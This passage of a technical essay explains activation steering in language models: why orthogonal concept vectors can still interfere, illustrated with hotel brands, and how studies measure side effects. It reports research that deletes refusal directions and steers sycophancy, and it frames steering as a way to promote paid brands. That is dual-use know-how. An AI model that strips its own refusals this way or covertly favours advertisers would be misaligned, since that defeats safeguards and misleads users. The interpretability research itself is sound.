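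Earlier psychological research had found that three dimensions explain most of the variation in human ratings: evaluation (good–bad), potency (strong–weak) and activity (active–passive). Kozlowski and Boutyline found that the three-dimensional subspace from the models' axes closely matches the one from the survey. The first component runs from negative to positive in both, but the second and third match less well individually. Scherbakov and colleagues used different concepts and models and also found that the strongest shared direction runs from bad to good. It accounts for about 23 to 25 per cent of the total squared length.

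The axes overlap less in the larger model, but its greater width probably isn't the direct reason. Going from 3,072 to 8,192 dimensions reduces the part of a typical cosine that is due to chance by less than 0.01. The larger model may have learned to separate the scales better. The measurements also come from different depths, 30 per cent of the way through the smaller model and 50 per cent through the larger one, and two models are too few to identify the cause.

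Superposition favours keeping concepts apart, because overlap causes interference. Kozlowski and Boutyline point to an opposing benefit of overlap, which Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart described in 1986. When related concepts share part of their representation, what a network learns about one carries over to the others. If Hyatt and Hilton both have a large "hotel" component, a model that learns that guests check in at a Hyatt in the afternoon can apply this to a Hilton. If the two brands' vectors were orthogonal, it would have to learn the fact twice. Training may therefore favour overlap between competing concepts even in a space with plenty of room to separate them.

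### Members of one category

In the earlier example of brands with a common "hotel" direction, two brands had a cosine of 0.36. More generally, suppose each brand's vector is the sum of a shared part and a private part, and the private parts are equally long and perpendicular to the shared part and to each other. The cosine between two brands is then the fraction of each vector's squared length that comes from the shared part. If the shared and private parts are equally long, the cosine is 0.5 and the vectors are 60 degrees apart. On these assumptions, the average cosines of 0.38 to 0.76 within Scherbakov and colleagues' families would mean the shared part makes up 38 to 76 per cent of the squared length.

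These figures assume a baseline of unrelated nouns, which leaves the hotel part in the vectors. Other baselines give very different angles from the same activations. The table shows the cosine between Hyatt and Hilton for ten hotel brands whose shared and private parts are equally long:

| Baseline subtracted from both brands | Cosine between Hyatt and Hilton |
|---|---|
| Average of unrelated nouns | 0.5 |
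| Average of all ten hotel brands | −0.11 |
| A third hotel brand | 0.5 |
| Average of Hyatt and Hilton | −1 |

The value in the second row is the −1/(K − 1) from the previous section, with K = 10 brands. In the third row, the shared hotel part cancels, but both vectors now contain the negative of the third brand's private part, which again makes up half of each vector's squared length. A researcher could correctly report that the two brands are nearly orthogonal, that they overlap heavily or that they are opposites, depending on which vectors were compared.

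Scherbakov and colleagues describe a similar problem with emotions. If the baseline is the average of many other emotions, most of them negative, the vector for "calm" mostly runs from bad feelings to good ones and hardly distinguishes calm from anxious. Changing the list of other emotions changes what the vector means. Scherbakov and colleagues avoid this by giving every concept a named opposite, but a concept such as a hotel chain has no natural opposite.

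The best baseline for brands depends on the purpose. When someone asks a model to recommend a hotel, the hotel topic is already active, so subtracting the category average works best because it isolates how one brand differs from the rest. In the ten-brand example, a push of size 10 along the resulting Hyatt vector lowers each of the nine rivals' readings by about 1.1, or 10 in total. A push of the same size along a Hyatt vector that uses unrelated nouns as the baseline raises each rival's reading by 5, because it also promotes hotels in general.

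When the vectors are equally long, the average cosine after this subtraction depends only on the number of brands, so the differences between pairs are more informative. Suppose five of the ten brands are luxury chains and five are budget chains, and each group has an extra shared part as long as a private part. After subtraction, two brands have a cosine of 0.29 if they are in the same group and −0.43 if they are in different groups, but the average is still −0.11. Reporting only this average would hide the fact that promoting one luxury chain also raises the readings of the other four.

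Without such groups, subtracting the average leaves the brands at the corners of a regular simplex, which is a triangle for three brands and a tetrahedron for four. Park, Choe and colleagues studied similar shapes in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024). Kozlowski and Boutyline describe that work as exploring how mutually exclusive categories form polytopes, which generalise flat-sided solids to any number of dimensions.

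It is uncertain how far this applies to brands. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that Park and colleagues examined only the final matrix, which scores the next token, and that their method works only for concepts whose names are single tokens. This excludes many brand names, including "Hyatt" in the Qwen3 models. The 2026 paper also examines intermediate layers, where researchers usually steer, and longer names, such as "Babe Ruth" in the category "baseball player".

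*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes this kind of structure to which words appear together in text. If that is right, competitors' vectors should share a large component, because the same travel guides and booking sites mention them all, and the component should be larger for close competitors than for distant ones.

### Estimation error makes vectors look more orthogonal

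A measured concept vector is the true vector plus an error that depends on which texts the researcher happened to use. Write the estimates for two concepts as v_A + e_A and v_B + e_B. If the errors are independent, then in a high-dimensional space they are usually almost perpendicular to each other and to the true vectors. They hardly change the dot product, but they make both estimates longer, which reduces the cosine:

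measured cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r_A·r_B), where r_A = |v_A|² / (|v_A|² + |e_A|²)

The reliability r_A is the expected cosine between two estimates of concept A's vector from separate, equally large sets of texts, so a researcher can measure it by collecting a second set. Dividing the measured cosine between the vectors for A and B by √(r_A·r_B) corrects for estimation error.

Noise in the estimates can make concept vectors look much closer to orthogonal than they are. In Scherbakov and colleagues' data, two independent estimates of the same concept had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47 with eight stories for each side. At a reliability of 0.43, two concepts with a true cosine of 0.5 would appear to have a cosine of about 0.22. With 128 stories, the cosine between independent estimates rose to between 0.91 and 0.93, and a true cosine of 0.5 would appear as 0.46.

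The formula fits these figures well. The squared length of the error should be inversely proportional to the number of stories, so a reliability of 0.43 with eight stories predicts 0.92 with 128. The halves of the full set had higher cosines than this rule predicts for 500 stories, probably because matched stories stayed in the same half. Much of what is specific to one setting then cancels when we subtract one side from the other.

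An unreliable vector can still detect its concept well, so accurate detection does not show that the vector's angles with other vectors are accurate. Even the eight-story vectors gave the right story a higher reading in 81 to 93 per cent of comparisons between stories from opposite sides. A vector from a single pair of prompts, such as Turner and colleagues' "Love" minus "Hate" vector, could look nearly perpendicular to many related concepts just because so much of it is specific to those two prompts.

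Errors shared by two estimates can also push their cosine up. If a researcher subtracts the same baseline from every brand, any error in the baseline enters all the vectors. If two brands' true vectors are orthogonal and the shared error has a tenth of the squared length of each, their measured cosine will be about 0.1 / 1.1 = 0.09. Scherbakov and colleagues guarded against shared errors in their split-half test by taking the two neighbouring concepts from different halves of the stories.

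The full-set vectors are so reliable that correcting for independent errors would hardly change their cosines. The correction matters more for claims of near-orthogonality. A measured cosine of 0.05 between two brand vectors is good evidence that they are almost perpendicular if their reliability is 0.95, but the true cosine could be 0.5 if their reliability is 0.1.

### Angles depend on how we measure length

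Even with perfect estimates, the angle between two concept vectors depends on the coordinates. At the last layer, we can stretch the space without changing the model's output, and stretching changes angles. We can also rotate the residual stream without changing the model's behaviour, as Elhage and colleagues observed, but rotations preserve angles.

Suppose each brand is a single token, and the final matrix scores Hyatt with the vector (0.6, 0.8) and Hilton with the orthogonal vector (0.8, −0.6). An activation of (5, 5) gives Hyatt a score of 7 and Hilton a score of 1. If we halve the first coordinate of every token vector and double the first coordinate of every final activation, the token vectors become (0.3, 0.8) and (0.4, −0.6), and the activation becomes (10, 5). The scores are still 7 and 1, but the cosine between the two token vectors changes from 0 to −0.58.

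*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) states that we can multiply all token vectors by any invertible matrix A, and all final activations by the inverse of its transpose, without changing the probability of any token. We therefore cannot tell from the model's output which of these versions has the correct angles.

Park, Choe and Veitch proposed a way to choose one, the causal inner product, which Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, restate. They begin with pairs of concepts that can vary freely, which they call causally separable. For example, English versus French and male versus female are causally separable, because all four combinations exist: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". A causal inner product is a replacement for the ordinary dot product that makes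 every such pair orthogonal. Their concrete example is

⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ·Cov(γ)⁻¹·y

where γ is the vector of a token drawn at random from the vocabulary and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of these vectors. It gives less weight to directions along which token vectors vary a lot. If they had a variance of 4 along the first coordinate of the hotel example and 1 along the second, with no correlation between the two, this formula would give the brands the cosine of −0.58.

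Competing brands are not causally separable in this sense, because a hotel chain's name cannot be both "Hyatt" and "Hilton" in the way that a word can be both French and female. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect the vectors for competing brands to be orthogonal, even under the inner product that makes causally separable concepts orthogonal.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. Orthogonality is a property of the model if two versions of it count as the same only when they are related by a rotation, but it depends on the choice of coordinates if any invertible change of coordinates is allowed.

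Stretching the space does not change how much a push raises each score. In the original coordinates of the hotel example, adding 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8) to the activation raises Hyatt's score by 10 and leaves Hilton's unchanged. In the stretched coordinates, the same push is (12, 8), and its dot product with Hilton's new vector, (0.4, −0.6), is still 0. Cross-effects are predicted by the dot product between a push and the direction that later computation reads, and this dot product is the same in both coordinate systems.

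## Can interventions interfere when the concept vectors are orthogonal?

If two concept vectors are orthogonal, pushing an activation along v_A doesn't change its projection onto v_B at the layer where the push happens. This independence isn't guaranteed after that layer. Later layers rescale the pushed activation, project it onto other directions and apply non-linear functions to it, and a final step turns scores into probabilities. Each of these operations can cause interference between concepts whose vectors are orthogonal.

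### Output competition

Suppose a model is about to name one of three hotel chains, and its scores (logits) are 2.0 for Hyatt, 1.5 for Hilton and 1.0 for Marriott. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. If an intervention adds 1 to Hyatt's score only, the probabilities become 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. Hilton loses almost half of its probability, although its score is still 1.5 and its odds against Marriott are still 1.65 to 1.

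In general, if an option has probability p and we raise its score by t, every rival's probability shrinks by the same factor:

new probability = old probability / (1 + p·(eᵗ − 1))

In the example, the divisor is 1.87. If Hyatt had started at 1 per cent, adding 1 to its score would have reduced its rivals' probabilities by less than 2 per cent. Rivals therefore lose much of their probability only when the promoted option ends up with a large share.

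Probabilities sum to one, so no arrangement of vectors can prevent this. The fall from 0.31 to 0.16 matters to an advertiser who pays for mentions of Hilton, whatever its cause. But testing whether the push disturbed the model's representation of Hilton requires a measure that competition does not affect, such as Hilton's odds relative to Marriott or the answer to a question about Hilton alone.

Competition also creates an interaction when we promote both brands. Adding 1 to Hilton's score alone raises its probability by 0.24, and adding 1 to Hyatt's alone lowers Hilton's probability by 0.14. These changes sum to a gain of 0.10, but adding 1 to both scores at once raises Hilton's probability by only 0.04. The effects of the two interventions add exactly when measured in log-odds against Marriott.

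Competition can also hide real overlap. If each unit of push raises an option's score by s, then

rate of change of log p = s − (average of s over all options, weighted by probability)

An option's probability rises only while its s is above the average, and the average rises as the strongly promoted options gain probability. Suppose Hyatt and Hilton start at 2 per cent each, unrelated words share the other 96 per cent, and each unit of push adds 1 to Hyatt's score and 0.5 to Hilton's. A push of 4 raises Hilton to about 7 per cent, but a push of 8 leaves it below 2 per cent because Hyatt then has 97 per cent. The effect on Hilton changes from an increase to a decrease even though the overlap is the same at both strengths.

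*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that, in a simplified model where each concept is a separate set of tokens, most tokens' probabilities show this rise and fall as steering strength increases. Tokens outside the promoted concept peak at lower strengths than tokens inside it, and only the tokens most strongly associated with the concept keep becoming more likely. The paper's experiments on eleven language models support these predictions. A cross-effect measured at one strength is therefore a poor guide to the cross-effect at another.

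### Normalisation

Nearly all current models rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each attention step, each FFN and the final matrix. The two common methods are RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root-mean-square of its coordinates, and LayerNorm, which subtracts the average coordinate first and then does the same. Both then multiply each coordinate by a learned weight, which we can ignore here.

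Rescaling makes every component depend on the length of the whole vector. Suppose we add a push that is perpendicular to the activation and r times as long. The total length grows by a factor of √(1 + r²), so after rescaling, every component perpendicular to the push shrinks to 1/√(1 + r²) of its former size. The table also shows what happens to Hilton's odds against Marriott if this takes place just before the final matrix and the push itself adds nothing to either score:

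| Length of push relative to activation | Other components after rescaling | Hilton's odds against Marriott |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 1.56 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 1.25 |

Small pushes have little effect, because the loss is about r²/2, which is half a per cent for a push a tenth as long as the activation. The last column can be used to distinguish normalisation from output competition, because normalisation moves the odds between two unpromoted brands towards even, while competition doesn't change them.

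In the three-dimensional example from the first section, the activation (5, 5, 1) had a Hilton reading of 1, and adding 10·v_A to promote Hyatt left that reading at 1. But the addition lengthened the activation from 7.1 to 17.1, so Hilton's reading fell from 0.14 to 0.06 as a fraction of the total length. Deleting a concept has the opposite effect. Removing Hyatt from the original activation shortened it to 1.4, which raised Hilton's fraction from 0.14 to 0.71.

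Trained models use this coupling. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies neurons in the last FFN of GPT-2 Small that have large output weights but hardly affect any token's score directly. They write almost exclusively along about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, which the model's final matrix barely responds to. This lengthens the residual stream vector, so the final LayerNorm shrinks all the scores together, which makes the model less confident but rarely changes its top prediction.

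To confirm this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average, once letting LayerNorm's divisor change and once holding it fixed. Fixing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six of the confidence neurons it removed a substantial part of the replacement's effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. They found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. A vector can therefore be almost perpendicular to every token's output vector and still change every token's probability.

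Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured how much the divisor matters for larger components in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They estimated the direct effect of each attention head in GPT-2 Small on the score of the correct next token, treating the divisor as fixed, and compared this with the effect of removing the head's output. The estimates were off by 49 per cent of the average effect, with a confidence interval from 30 to 66 per cent. They then retrained the model with a constant in place of the divisor, and the error disappeared. In GPT-2 Medium, the confidence neurons lost their effect after the same change. A head's whole output is not a steering vector, so the 49 per cent figure does not carry over directly to steering, but it shows that the coupling can be large when the model runs normally.

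Some steering methods restore the activation's original length after steering. One of them, spherical steering, rotates the activation towards the concept. According to *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), this is equivalent to adding the concept vector, with a strength chosen separately for each token, and then restoring the length. Restoring the length does not protect other concepts, because the squares of a fixed-length vector's perpendicular components have a fixed total, so a larger component along Hyatt leaves less for the others. Yun and colleagues' rescaling of the FFN vector has the same drawback.

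### Reading and writing directions

Orthogonal representations can interfere if a model writes a concept along one direction and reads it along another. Garg and colleagues showed that, for the same reason, overlapping representations need not interfere.

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, explain why the two directions differ, using image-recognition networks. In the model they start from, an activation is

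x = α·s + β·d

where s is the concept's writing direction, α is how strongly the concept is present, and d is a distractor, meaning a direction along which activations vary for unrelated reasons. To recover α, a network needs a reading direction w with w·s = 1 and w·d = 0. The reading direction has to be perpendicular to the distractor, so it generally does not point along s.

For example, in two dimensions, let the perpendicular writing directions be v_A = (1, 0) for Hyatt and v_B = (0, 1) for Hilton. Suppose that any text about travel also moves activations along d = (2, 1). A Hilton detector that does not respond to travel in general must be perpendicular to d, and the one that gives v_B a reading of 1 is w_B = (−0.5, 1). For an activation with 3 units of Hilton and 4 units of travel, 3·v_B + 4·d = (8, 7), this detector gives the correct reading, −4 + 7 = 3, while reading along v_B would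 give 7. But w_B·v_A = −0.5, so a push of 10 towards Hyatt lowers the Hilton reading by 5, even though v_A·v_B = 0.

The interference can be one-way. If the model reads Hyatt along (1, 0), a push towards Hilton leaves the Hyatt reading unchanged, while a push towards Hyatt still lowers the Hilton reading.

The kind of direction a researcher gets depends on how they estimate it. A difference of means estimates the writing direction if the distractor is unrelated to the concept, because the distractor then cancels out. A linear classifier trained to detect the concept estimates a reading direction. Comparing two differences of means, or two classifiers, therefore compares two directions of the same kind, whereas a cross-effect depends on one writing direction and one reading direction.

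When reading and writing directions coincide, right angles do protect against this kind of interference. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, prove a result of this kind for a model in which each concept's reading vector is its writing vector and the readings determine the output scores linearly. They compare the output after a push on concept j with an ideal output in which only concept j has changed. Their bound on the average discrepancy has one part for interference that was there before the push, and another proportional to

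(size of push)² × (sum of squared cosines between concept j and all other concepts)

If all the concept vectors are orthogonal, both parts are zero. The probabilities in the ideal output also sum to one, so if a rival concept loses probability only because another concept gains it, that loss does not count as a discrepancy.

They also tested the idea with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a long list. They inserted one with 65,536 features halfway through Gemma 2 2B and trained it with a penalty on overlap between features. When they replaced the feature for "Mike" in an arithmetic problem with one for the prefix "aqua", the model wrote about Aquaman instead and still reached the right answer, 624. Stronger penalties made such interventions more isolated without reducing accuracy on arithmetic problems.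 These results are encouraging for anyone who can retrain a model, but Miller and colleagues fine-tuned the rest of the model with the new features in place. Later layers could therefore adapt to those features, whereas an unmodified model with two perpendicular concept vectors has had no such training.

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, do without the assumption that the two directions coincide. In a sparse autoencoder, let feature j have strength z_j, writing direction d_j and reading direction w_j. While the set of active features stays the same, the strength of an active feature i satisfies

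z_i = (w_i·d_i)·z_i + (sum over the other active features j of (w_i·d_j)·z_j) + b_i + (w_i·remainder)

where b_i is a constant and the remainder is the part of the activation that the features fail to reproduce. The contribution of feature j to the reading of feature i depends on w_i·d_j. The dot product of the two writing directions, d_i·d_j, does not appear in the equation at all.

### How non-linear layers couple perpendicular pushes

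The approximation for small pushes in the first section used only g, the direction in which some later quantity f is most sensitive to changes in the activation. A more accurate approximation includes second-order terms:

f(h + a·v_A + b·v_B) ≈ f(h) + a·(g·v_A) + b·(g·v_B) + ½a²·(v_AᵀHv_A) + ½b²·(v_BᵀHv_B) + ab·(v_AᵀHv_B)

Here H is the table of second derivatives, which records how the sensitivity to each coordinate changes as we move along the others. The first five terms come from the starting point and the two separate pushes, and the last, mixed term is their interaction. Orthogonality makes v_Aᵀv_B zero, but H stretches and turns one of the vectors before the dot product, so v_AᵀHv_B is generally not zero.

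The FFN neurons in many current models, including Llama and Qwen, multiply two readings, one of which first goes through a smooth non-linear function. As a simplified example without that function, suppose a neuron outputs x·y, where x is the Hyatt reading, y is the Hilton reading, and the two directions are perpendicular. Both readings start at 1, so the output is 1. A push of 2 towards either Hyatt or Hilton alone raises the output to 3, a gain of 2. The two separate gains add up to 4, but both pushes together raise the output to 3 × 3 = 9, a gain of 8. The extra 4 is the mixed term, since ab is 4 and v_AᵀHv_B is 1 for this neuron.

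Pushing only one concept also changes how the model responds to the other. An extra unit of Hilton in the text raises this neuron's output by 1 before the push towards Hyatt and by 3 after it. A test on prompts that never mention Hilton could miss this change.

Thresholds produce more abrupt interactions. A neuron might output the amount by which x + y exceeds 10, and 0 otherwise. If both readings start at 0, raising either one to 8 leaves the output at 0, but raising both to 8 makes it 6. Attention also creates competition, because each attention head uses softmax to divide its weight among text positions. If three positions have scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0, raising the first by 1 nearly halves the weight of the second, as happened with the hotels' probabilities.

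The interaction term grows with the product of the two interventions' strengths. Doubling both strengths doubles the first-order effects but quadruples the interaction term, so two interventions can be nearly independent at low strength and clearly interfere at high strength.

Baroni and colleagues have indirect evidence that such non-linear effects matter in practice. They used 480 prompts in which the model had to complete a sentence with the right name. They replaced activations from one prompt with activations from another and compared the change in the output with a forecast based on g alone. The forecast had errors, and it was no more accurate in the GPT-2 model without LayerNorm, so they concluded that the errors probably come from other non-linear parts of the transformer. Replacing the whole activation is a larger change than most steering, so the errors for typical steering may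 be smaller.

### Representational independence

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested directly whether perpendicular directions stay independent as an activation passes through a model. They started with a difference-of-means direction linked to whether a model refuses a request, and searched for another direction that was also linked to refusal but exactly perpendicular to the first. They then deleted one direction and measured the cosine between the other and the activations at each layer, on 128 prompts.

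When two concept directions are orthogonal, deleting one from an activation does not change the activation's component along the other at the point of deletion. But in later layers, deleting either direction lowered the activation's cosine similarity with the other. Deletion shortens the activation, which by itself would raise that cosine, so the drop must come from what the later layers compute.

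They therefore propose a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent if, at every layer in the chosen set,

cos(x, λ) = cos(x after deleting μ, λ)
cos(x, μ) = cos(x after deleting λ, μ)

where x is the activation at that layer and the deletion applies at every layer up to and including it. The criterion therefore covers linear and non-linear effects that build up on the way through the model. When Wollschläger and colleagues added a penalty for violating it to their search, they found directions that barely affected each other. Such directions exist, but requiring a right angle was not enough to find them.

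Both directions in the first test influenced the same decision, so they were more likely to be connected than the directions for two arbitrary concepts. The experiment disproves the general rule that orthogonal directions are independent, but it does not show how often the rule fails for, say, two hotel chains. The criterion covers only deletion, so two directions that meet it could still affect each other when we add large multiples of them. It also covers only activations, so raising the probability of one brand could still lower the probability of another even if their directions meet the criterion.

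The theory of causally separable concepts does not support the rule either. As *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) restates it, the theory implies that independent concepts have orthogonal vectors, but the rule requires the converse, that concepts with orthogonal vectors are independent.

### Overlapping vectors can be harmless

The part that two concept vectors share may cancel out in later steps. Suppose pushing the model towards Hyatt also promotes hotels in general, adding 5 to the score of every hotel chain. This makes hotel names more likely relative to other words. But if the model is going to name a hotel anyway, the 5 cancels in the softmax, and only the part of the push specific to Hyatt affects which hotel it names.

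Reading directions can also offset an overlap, as in Garg and colleagues' construction, but they then amplify noise. Let v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0.6, 0.8), with a cosine of 0.6. If the model reads A along (1, −0.75) and B along (0, 1.25), each reading is 1 for its own concept and 0 for the other, so a push of any size along one vector leaves the reading of the other unchanged. However, both reading directions have length 1.25, so they amplify random noise by a quarter compared with a reading direction of length 1. In general, the factor is 1/√(1 − cos²). For warmth and empathy, which had a cosine of 0.943 in Scherbakov and colleagues' measurements, it would be 3.

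Costa and Tolooshams found a similar arrangement in sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of Pythia-160M. When they allowed the reading and writing directions to differ, features that were often active together tended to have writing directions with positive cosine similarity, but the products w_i·d_j stayed close to zero. This shows that training can produce such an arrangement, but the autoencoder is a tool for analysing the language model, whose own layers may not use it.

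Overlap also matters less when two concepts rarely occur together. Costa and Tolooshams define the effective interference between two features as

(dot product of writing directions) × (frequency with which both are active) × (average product of their strengths when both are active)

If two features have a cosine of 0.5 and are active together in 1 per cent of texts, where the product of their strengths averages 4, their effective interference is 0.5 × 0.01 × 4 = 0.02. If the cosine is only 0.05 but the features are active together in half of all texts, with the same average product, it is 0.1, five times as much. Features that are never active together have zero effective interference, whatever the angle between them. During training, the autoencoders' total squared overlap rose while their squared effective interference fell from an early peak, so most of the overlap ended up between features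 that were rarely active together. Perpendicular features never interfere by this definition, so the measure cannot detect any of the mechanisms described above. Costa and Tolooshams also caution that it does not measure effects on later behaviour.

Concepts that rarely occur together rarely interfere, but steering can make them occur together more often. If Hilton is active in 5 per cent of texts and Hyatt is active in a fifth of those, the two overlap in 1 per cent of texts. Pushing Hyatt at every text position raises the overlap to 5 per cent. Steering can also make the constant b_i inaccurate. If other concepts usually add 3 to a feature's reading, a constant of −3 corrects for them on average, but if steering raises their contribution to 13, the reading is too high by 10. Choosing a reading direction w_B such that w_B·v_A = 0 is more robust, because a push of any size along v_A then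 leaves the reading of B unchanged, at least until normalisation or another non-linear step is applied.

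## Does steering one concept change others, and does the angle predict it?

In experiments on real models, steering one concept often changes what the model writes about others. The angle between two concepts predicts these changes well for word meanings such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly, but poorly for behaviours such as agreeing with a user's false claims. However, the experiments also differ in many other ways, so this contrast may come from their designs more than from the concepts.

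### Word meanings

Kozlowski and Boutyline asked Llama models questions such as whether they associate "piano" more with "soft" or "hard", and recorded the probabilities of the two answers. They then repeated the questions while steering "piano" towards a different quality, such as "beautiful". The cross-effect of beautiful–ugly on soft–hard is the resulting change in the probability of "soft", averaged over all 360 words in the survey.

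To steer, they added a push a third as long as the activation itself:

h → h + 0.33·|h|·v

where v is the unit vector of the axis. They did this at one layer, and only at the two places where the word appears in the prompt. The answer comes later in the text, so the push could not raise the probability of "soft" directly. It could only change how the model represented the piano. They repeated this for all 32 questions and the other 31 axes, in both directions, which gives 992 ordered pairs of axes with 720 steered answers for each. This design also rules out output competition between the two concepts, because "beautiful" is not one of the answers to the question about softness.

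The cosine between two axes strongly predicted both the size and the direction of the cross-effect, as expected from the linear rule in the first section. Results were similar in Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 32 billion parameters. At a cosine of 0.22, typical of the axes in the 3B Llama model, the push changes the other reading by about 7 per cent of the activation's length. At the cosine typical of random directions, the change would be only 0.6 per cent.

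Measuring in percentage points made many cross-effects look close to zero in the smaller Qwen3 model, because the model was often almost certain of its answer before steering. If "soft" has a probability of 1 per cent, doubling it adds only one percentage point, while the same change in log-odds would raise a probability of 50 per cent to 67 per cent. When Kozlowski and Boutyline used the log-odds scale, the cluster around zero disappeared.

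An earlier experiment found the same pattern. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) shifted a word's starting vector, before the first layer, by 0.35 of its length along one of 28 axes. They then rescaled the vector to its original length and measured the effect on the other axes in three Gemma 3 models. In all three, the effect on another axis rose with the cosine between the two axes (p < 0.001). In the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, the effect averaged 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs.

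These experiments don't prove that the overlap between the vectors causes the cross-effects, because axes with a high cosine also tend to be ones that people associate with each other. In the 12B Gemma model, Kozlowski and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between the cosines and the correlations in the human survey. A model that represents a piano as beautiful might infer that it is soft, as a person might, even if the steering vector had no component along soft–hard. Removing the soft–hard component from the steering vector and measuring again would separate the two explanations.

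Kozlowski and colleagues also tried forcing the axes apart by whitening, the change of coordinates behind the causal inner product, which Park, Choe and Veitch had used to reduce cross-effects. This lowered the average correlation between the words' positions on the axes and people's ratings by about 20 per cent, so some of the overlap seems to be part of what the axes mean.

### Weaker cross-effects in a larger model

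Both the cross-effects and the intended effects of steering were much smaller in the 70B Llama model than in the 3B one. The intended effects were about ten times smaller, so steering a word towards "beautiful" did much less to make the 70B model call it beautiful. Kozlowski and Boutyline conclude that the larger model is mainly more resistant to steering. Its smaller cross-effects therefore may not mean that it keeps concepts more separate.

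Suppose a push towards "beautiful" raises the probability of that answer by 20 points in a small model and also raises "soft" by 6 points. In a large model, the same push raises them by 2 points and 0.6 points. The cross-effect on "soft" is ten times smaller in the large model, but it is 30 per cent of the intended effect in both. Pushing the large model hard enough to get a 20-point change would bring back much of the cross-effect. To compare how independent the concepts are in different models, we should divide the cross-effect by the intended effect.

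The typical cosine between axes is about 0.15 in the larger model and 0.22 in the smaller one, so the linear rule predicts that this ratio should be only about a third lower in the larger model. It is unclear why steering has less effect in the larger model. One possible reason is that Kozlowski and Boutyline steered it at a greater relative depth, by which point attention may already have copied much of the information about the word to the position where the model answers.

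### Side effects on other behaviours

Rating a word is a simple task, and interventions on a model's behaviour could have more complicated side effects. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, measured them across 18 datasets. In this benchmark, which first appeared in September 2025 as SteeringControl, they steer a model to change its refusals, hallucinations or social bias, and then test it on everything else. They call the side effects entanglement and score them as

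entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)² over the other datasets)

Suppose steering changes the scores on four other datasets by +10, −10, 0 and 0 points. The average change is zero, but the entanglement is 7.1 points because the changes are squared before they are averaged, so gains and losses don't cancel. An improvement therefore raises entanglement as much as an equal deterioration, and random changes in the answers raise it too.

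Siu and colleagues tested five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Entanglement was highest for moral and political judgements and for a group of social behaviours that includes sycophancy and favouring particular brands. It was above 10 points for these in Llama and about 5 points in the other two models, but always below 2 points for reasoning. Some individual changes were much larger than these averages; the worst deterioration in a social behaviour was 76 per cent.

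Steering towards the same goal could have opposite side effects in different models. Reducing hallucinations moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Scherbakov and colleagues found similar angles between concepts across models from these two families. They did not use Siu and colleagues' vectors, but the comparison is a reason to doubt that the angles between concepts alone determine the side effects.

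Side effects also depended on how the steering vector was estimated and applied. In Llama, two methods improved the score for extrinsic hallucination (claims supported by neither the prompt nor the training data) by roughly half. One adds a difference of means, and the other adds the direction along which the activations from contrasting examples vary most. The first also made the model contradict its prompt more often, while the second made it do so less often.

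Siu and colleagues measure effectiveness as the share of the gap that steering closes between the original score and a perfect score. For hallucination, a different method had the best ratio of effectiveness to entanglement in each model, and the best ratios ranged from 0.04 in Gemma to 1.76 in Llama. For bias, the best ratios were between 5.6 and 8.4, but partly because steering changed little overall, closing less than 20 per cent of the gap.

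By default, Siu and colleagues rejected any layer and strength that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Dropping this rule often more than doubled the entanglement. Steering only when a prompt's activations resembled those of the target behaviour reduced it again but did not eliminate it. Siu and colleagues hypothesize that superposition may cause entanglement, but their benchmark doesn't measure the angles between the behaviours' directions.

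### Behaviours that share one decision

Sharma and colleagues measured both the geometry and the cross-effects in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They divided refusal and sycophancy into categories, which for sycophancy were statements about geography, history, maths and science, and matters of opinion. They then tested whether deleting one category's subspace affected the model's behaviour on the others.

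To find a category's subspace, they took matched pairs of prompts, one that encourages the behaviour and one that discourages it, and subtracted one prompt's last-token activations from the other's. They then subtracted the average difference from each pair's difference and kept the two directions along which the results varied most. They measured the behaviour by the decision margin, which is the log-probability of one fixed response minus that of the alternative. A margin of 0 means the two are equally probable, and a margin of 2.3 means the first is ten times as probable.

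Since every category ends in the same decision, the subspaces might overlap only because each contains the directions that drive that decision. To test this, Sharma and colleagues pooled the differences from all categories, found the main directions of variation, and chose the two whose readings correlated most strongly with the margin. They removed the plane of these two directions, which they call the decision subspace, from the differences before computing the overlap between categories. In the refusal data, the average overlap was then 0.67 in Llama-3-8B, 0.33 in Mistral-7B and 0.27 in Gemma-2-9B, compared with about 0.0005 for random planes.

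The table shows how deleting each category's subspace changed the sycophancy margin in Gemma-2-9B, at the eighth layer from the output. Positive numbers mean more sycophancy. The last column gives the smallest angle between each subspace and the decision subspace.

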